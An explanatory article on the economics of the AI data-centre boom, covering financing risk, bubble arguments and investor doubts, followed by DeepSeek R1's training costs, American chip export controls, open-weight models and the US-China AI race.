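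The direct loss from halting construction would be smaller. In September 2025 Deutsche Bank warned that America might already be in recession without the tech industry's AI spending. But Jason Furman later estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. The total is about 0.6% if the effect of the stock market boom is included. Foreign suppliers would therefore bear much of the loss if orders stopped. American electricity companies plan to invest $1.4trn between 2025 and 2030, partly for data centres, and could ask ordinary customers to pay for unneeded power lines.

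A lender's risk depends heavily on the resale value of used chips. In an example from DSHR, a borrower defaults a year after buying its chips. A lender that assumes a five-year life values them at 80% of the purchase price, but a buyer who knows that a better chip is coming might offer 20%. If the lender had advanced 70% of the price and received no repayments, it would lose most of its money on a loan it had thought was safe.

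The source of finance affects how far the losses spread if the bet fails. If a company pays for a data centre out of its own profits, its shareholders lose money but nobody defaults. If it borrowed, missed payments can force it to sell assets, which lowers the value of other borrowers' collateral. In the British railway crash of the 1840s, investors bore the losses while the major banks escaped, according to Transformer. America's railways raised more than three-quarters of their construction money from bonds, according to Fortune (2026). When revenue fell, many could not service their debts and went bankrupt. Construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896.

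Morgan Stanley expected Big Tech to supply $1.4trn of the nearly $3trn in spending from its capital budgets, leaving about $1.5trn to come from outside lenders and investors. Some deals also make it hard to see who owes what. In October 2025 Meta sold $30bn of bonds and raised another $30bn through a joint venture that kept the debt off its balance sheet.

If the data-centre boom ended in a bust, it would probably leave less behind than the railway boom did. The ducts that hold fibre-optic cable last for decades, and so do a data centre's buildings and power systems, but the chips inside don't. Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions at University College London, compares data centres to very expensive steel plants, because they add production capacity without opening up a new market the way a railway does.

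### Was it a bubble?

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025) that the spending was a bubble about to burst. He thought that language models had reached their peak and that more chips would not lead to AGI. Companies were getting little from the technology; an MIT report had found that 95% of corporate pilot projects failed to raise revenue growth. The labs were losing billions, and one forecast put the whole generative-AI market at only $85bn in 2029. Nvidia's shares traded at almost 48 times its earnings, compared with 15 times for S&P 500 companies outside the seven tech giants. Servers also last only three to five years, whereas a railway lasts 40 to 50.

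The technical part of this argument, which relied partly on Apple's puzzle experiments, does not hold for the models of 2026. The sales forecast looks just as wrong. Storm cited projected revenue of $2bn-4bn for Anthropic in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic took in $17bn, according to Nolan, and OpenAI took in $10bn, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Their combined annual rate of $108bn is more than the forecast for the entire market in 2029.

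But Storm's figures were too optimistic about OpenAI's losses. They put the total at $28bn from 2026 to 2028. GameBusiness.jp (2026) puts the company's operating loss at about $10.9bn for the third quarter of 2026 alone, and three such quarters would exceed Storm's total.

The case for the spending rests on demand. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had grown by 48% and that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

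Some of that demand is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from AI labs spending investors' money, including money from the cloud companies themselves. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895bn, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at its current pace. It can pay if its sales keep growing quickly, but if they level off, the cloud companies will have built data centres for a customer that can't pay for them.

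Whether the bet was sound also depends on who gets the profits. Krugman, in *When the Chips Are Down*, argued that the spending made sense only if AI paid off on a large scale and the first companies kept much of the gain. Cheaper models that are almost as good, especially Chinese ones, could compete that gain away. Anthropic's filing shows some of this pressure. Lower prices and discounts took about $600m off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, though higher usage has easily outweighed that so far.

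### Investors grow less patient

The first serious doubts of 2026 came in the summer. Krugman described a fall in South Korea's share index, which depends heavily on chipmakers, as "a real crisis of faith". He thought it did not point to an American recession, partly because so much of the equipment was imported. In *More bubble signs*, Coggan pointed to the rapid fall of Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had built up more than $20bn in assets, and thought the peak must be close if it had not already passed.

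Even so, spending kept rising. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210bn in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks $1trn is likely in 2027 unless the industry slows down. Nvidia, which sells many of the chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8bn in November, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* gives a figure of $46.7bn for mid-2025. Nvidia's sales show that its customers are still buying, but they are a cost to those customers and little evidence of whether the chips will pay for themselves.

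The four companies can no longer comfortably cover this spending themselves. Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209bn to $62bn in a year, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. So they are borrowing more, and Coggan cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $570bn of AI-related debt for 2026. Insuring against default by one of the big AI spenders used to cost a third of the average for companies with good credit ratings, and now costs 80% more than that average. The boom has moved some way from the British model of railway finance towards the American one.

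Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% on October 29th, the worst trading day in its history, partly because of its spending on data centres and partly because growth in its search business was slowing. Amazon's shares fell by about 7% after its results, while Microsoft's rose by about 4%.

The 2025 spending now looks like a better bet than it did at the time, because the capacity it bought is scarce and in use, but it has not yet paid for itself. Harris Kupperman, an investor quoted by Transformer, estimated that the industry needed $160bn of revenue a year for a decade to break even on its 2025 investment, and later doubled the figure because the equipment would age so fast. The two leading labs' combined annual revenue is about two-thirds of the lower figure and a third of the higher one. Other companies also earn money from AI, but the 2026 investment is about twice as large and needs additional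 revenue to break even.

The later spending therefore depends on very fast growth, which has become less certain. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, and the company returned to an operating loss of $567m, though it made a profit before share-based pay and charitable charges. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50bn at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

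## What did DeepSeek change in the race between America and China?

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou founded by a hedge-fund manager, posed the first serious challenge to the belief that only vast spending could produce the best AI. On January 20th 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, it released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download free and whose test scores were close to those of OpenAI's o1. On January 27th Nvidia lost $589bn, or 17%, of its market value. Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* calls this the biggest one-day loss by any company in history.

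Semafor's *Flagship* (2025) reported that investors were reassessing the tech giants' data-centre plans, including $65bn at Meta. If a small Chinese lab could match OpenAI for about $6m, as many headlines said, Nvidia might sell far fewer chips.

### What the $5.6m paid for

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a language model it had released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576m, based on 2.788m chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That covers only the final training run, leaving out salaries and, as the paper says, all earlier research and experiments. The rent reflects a share of the chips' price, but a lab that buys its chips pays much more upfront. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61m at an illustrative $30,000 each.

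Even so, the run was cheap, for several reasons. V3 has 671bn parameters but uses only 37bn of them for each token (a word or part of a word), so it does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would do if it used them all. It does much of that arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which need less memory and are quicker to process. It also compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory as it writes, which makes it cheaper to run. Finally, DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating. This mattered because the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with American export rules, had slower links between chips.

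Turning V3 into R1 cost only another $294,000, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the main experiment, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked whether the final result was right. Each answer's score depended on how it compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely, without anyone writing out worked solutions. On a mathematics competition for high-school students, this raised accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek added further stages of training to make the finished model's output easier to read. R1 scored 79.8% on the competition, compared with 79.2% for o1, but it trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions and on two of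 the four programming tests.

### Why cheaper AI can mean more chips

The Economist saw "far more winners than losers" that week, in a passage quoted by *Fareed's Global Briefing* (2025). The winners included Apple, which had not spent billions on building AI, and smaller labs that could copy DeepSeek's improvements. The Knowledge's *A wake-up call for America's self-satisfied tech barons* relays The Economist's view that consumers were the real winners. The Economist argued that to transform the economy, AI has to be cheap, easy to build on and outside the control of any one country or company. Britain, for example, would gain more from using AI in government if most of the savings did not go to Silicon Valley in fees.

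The Economist also expected greater efficiency to increase the use of AI, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* recounts the English economist William Stanley Jevons's observation in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised the demand for coal. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a day on 1m queries at one cent each. If the cost per query falls by 90%, the company will spend $20,000 if its use rises twentyfold, but only $5,000 if its use rises fivefold. The paradox therefore holds only if use rises enough to outweigh the lower cost, which in this case means more than tenfold.

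Reasoning models make a strong response more likely, because they write far more text for each question. R1's answers grew steadily longer during training. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has more than doubled since mid-2025, so the investors who sold in January 2025 were wrong about demand for chips. The revenue growth is weaker evidence for the paradox, because models have also become much more capable, which would have raised demand at any price.

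### Did export controls backfire?

America began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, suggested that the ban may have made Chinese researchers more innovative. Three days before R1's release, Axios (2025) had argued that the controls may have preserved a short American lead but had also sped up China's progress in efficiency. Nvidia's Jensen Huang objects on commercial grounds, saying that giving up the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

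The efficiency argument is weaker than it seems because methods spread. DeepSeek published its own, and a technique that halves the computing needed for a training run helps an American lab at least as much as a Chinese one. Chips are much harder to copy. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5m AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6m. Each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 25 times smaller. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the machines that print the densest chips, and China is unlikely to produce its own before 2030. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until then.

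Critics have a better case when they say that the controls push China towards home-made chips. Beijing put more resources into its own AI industry after DeepSeek's success, DW reported a year later. Parekh (2026), drawing on the *New York Times*, writes in *AI* that Beijing has also blocked imports of Nvidia chips and pressed companies to buy Chinese ones. But this weakens Huang's argument too, because if Beijing wants Huawei to win those orders anyway, America cannot keep the market simply by allowing sales.

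Washington has changed its mind repeatedly, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) record:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the rule |
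| Late 2025 | After a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump says he will let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 |
| January 2026 | The government begins to consider H200 export applications case by case |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad |

In April 2025 the administration also halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it allowed them again in July. Under the later H200 arrangement, the chips passed through America so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

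The November rule deals with a gap in the controls. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in Malaysia, for example. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. That limit is well below the size of the cluster that trained V3. Data centres already over it have 90 days to get a licence.

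The day after the government filed the rule, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Colette Kress, who was running the company during Huang's brief absence, gave no reason. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had sold $2.4bn of such chips to China in the previous quarter. That was only about 2% of its revenue.

### The gap in late 2026

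In October 2026, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind American ones, according to reporting by The Information cited by Parekh. They thought the gap could grow to nine months if American labs stopped distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively since September. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists this crackdown and export controls among the pressures on Chinese labs.

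Some Chinese labs kept up by using American chips, so a gap of a few months is weak evidence that the controls have achieved little. Moonshot, another Chinese lab, got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and relied on them to train its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. It has since dropped a $150m deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Because the controls have been leaky, the past two years are little guide to how Chinese labs would fare under tight ones.

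The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to work out how much power the computers could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, with a range of about 3% to 12%. Only two other Chinese sites that they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed the one in Inner Mongolia.

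China has plenty of electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) says this could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power makes less efficient chips easier to tolerate, but it cannot make up for chips that Huawei has not produced.

Huawei's chips are nonetheless good enough for some commercial work. DeepSeek says the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in December 2026. Weak chips can share the work of answering users' questions more easily than the work of training a frontier model, so this is better evidence that China can run its models without Nvidia than that it can train new ones without it.

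### Why open-weight models matter

A country can trail in computing power and still supply the models that much of the world uses. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. Foreign companies can run it on their own chips, so China does not have to provide the computing power. America also could not easily ban it. Karen Hao, a journalist who covers AI, told the Reuters Institute that no government can enforce a ban on a model already freely available online.

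Parekh writes that Chinese models accounted for the largest share of use in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the wider market may look different. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 urged American companies to release open models so that Beijing would not gain influence from the world's reliance on Chinese ones.

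That influence has limits. DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss subjects such as Tiananmen Square, but Hao pointed out that developers abroad had already made hundreds of variants of its models, many probably without the censorship. Openness also makes it harder for DeepSeek to fund research, because any cloud company can sell access to R1 without paying DeepSeek. A year after the release, *China's DeepSeek year*, an episode of The Economist's podcast "Drum Tower", looked back at the company's influence on the AI industry in China and abroad.

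### Is it a race?

The two governments describe different goals. Trump's foreword to the Action Plan called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", but the plan did not mention AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on it, told TIME that most people in the administration thought a self-improving AI was unlikely to take off. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on adoption, with a target of more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher quoted in an article posted on SemiWiki, says that people interpret the goal of the race in many ways. America could build AGI first while China gets more use out of ordinary AI.

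Being first matters most if the leader stays ahead. If America is six months ahead when AI automates research and makes progress ten times as fast, then by the time China reaches the same point, America will have made progress that would once have taken five years. China then speeds up too, so it remains six months behind on the calendar. The lead becomes permanent only if America uses those months to do something China cannot undo, or if China lacks the computing power to follow.

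DeepSeek's R1 is evidence that a lead in methods does not last. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and kept its full reasoning hidden, yet DeepSeek had a close match about four months later. A lead in chips would last longer, and rivals could not distil a lab's best model if the lab kept it private.

Fear of losing has shaped American policy, whether or not a winner could stay ahead. Hao hoped that DeepSeek would discredit using China as an excuse to avoid regulation, since a Chinese firm had caught up even though America had left its own firms alone. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, instead told the White House in March 2025 that DeepSeek showed America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and asked it to cut regulation. By September 2026, Axios reported, Scott Bessent was arguing against a pause by warning that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters".

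Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, sees no conflict between safety and trying to win, because winning is worthless if the technology works against the people who built it. Bessent's argument is strongest against a long pause by America alone, which could use up a lead of a few months. It is much weaker against a delay of several weeks at one lab, and it does not apply to an agreement that verifiably slowed both countries.
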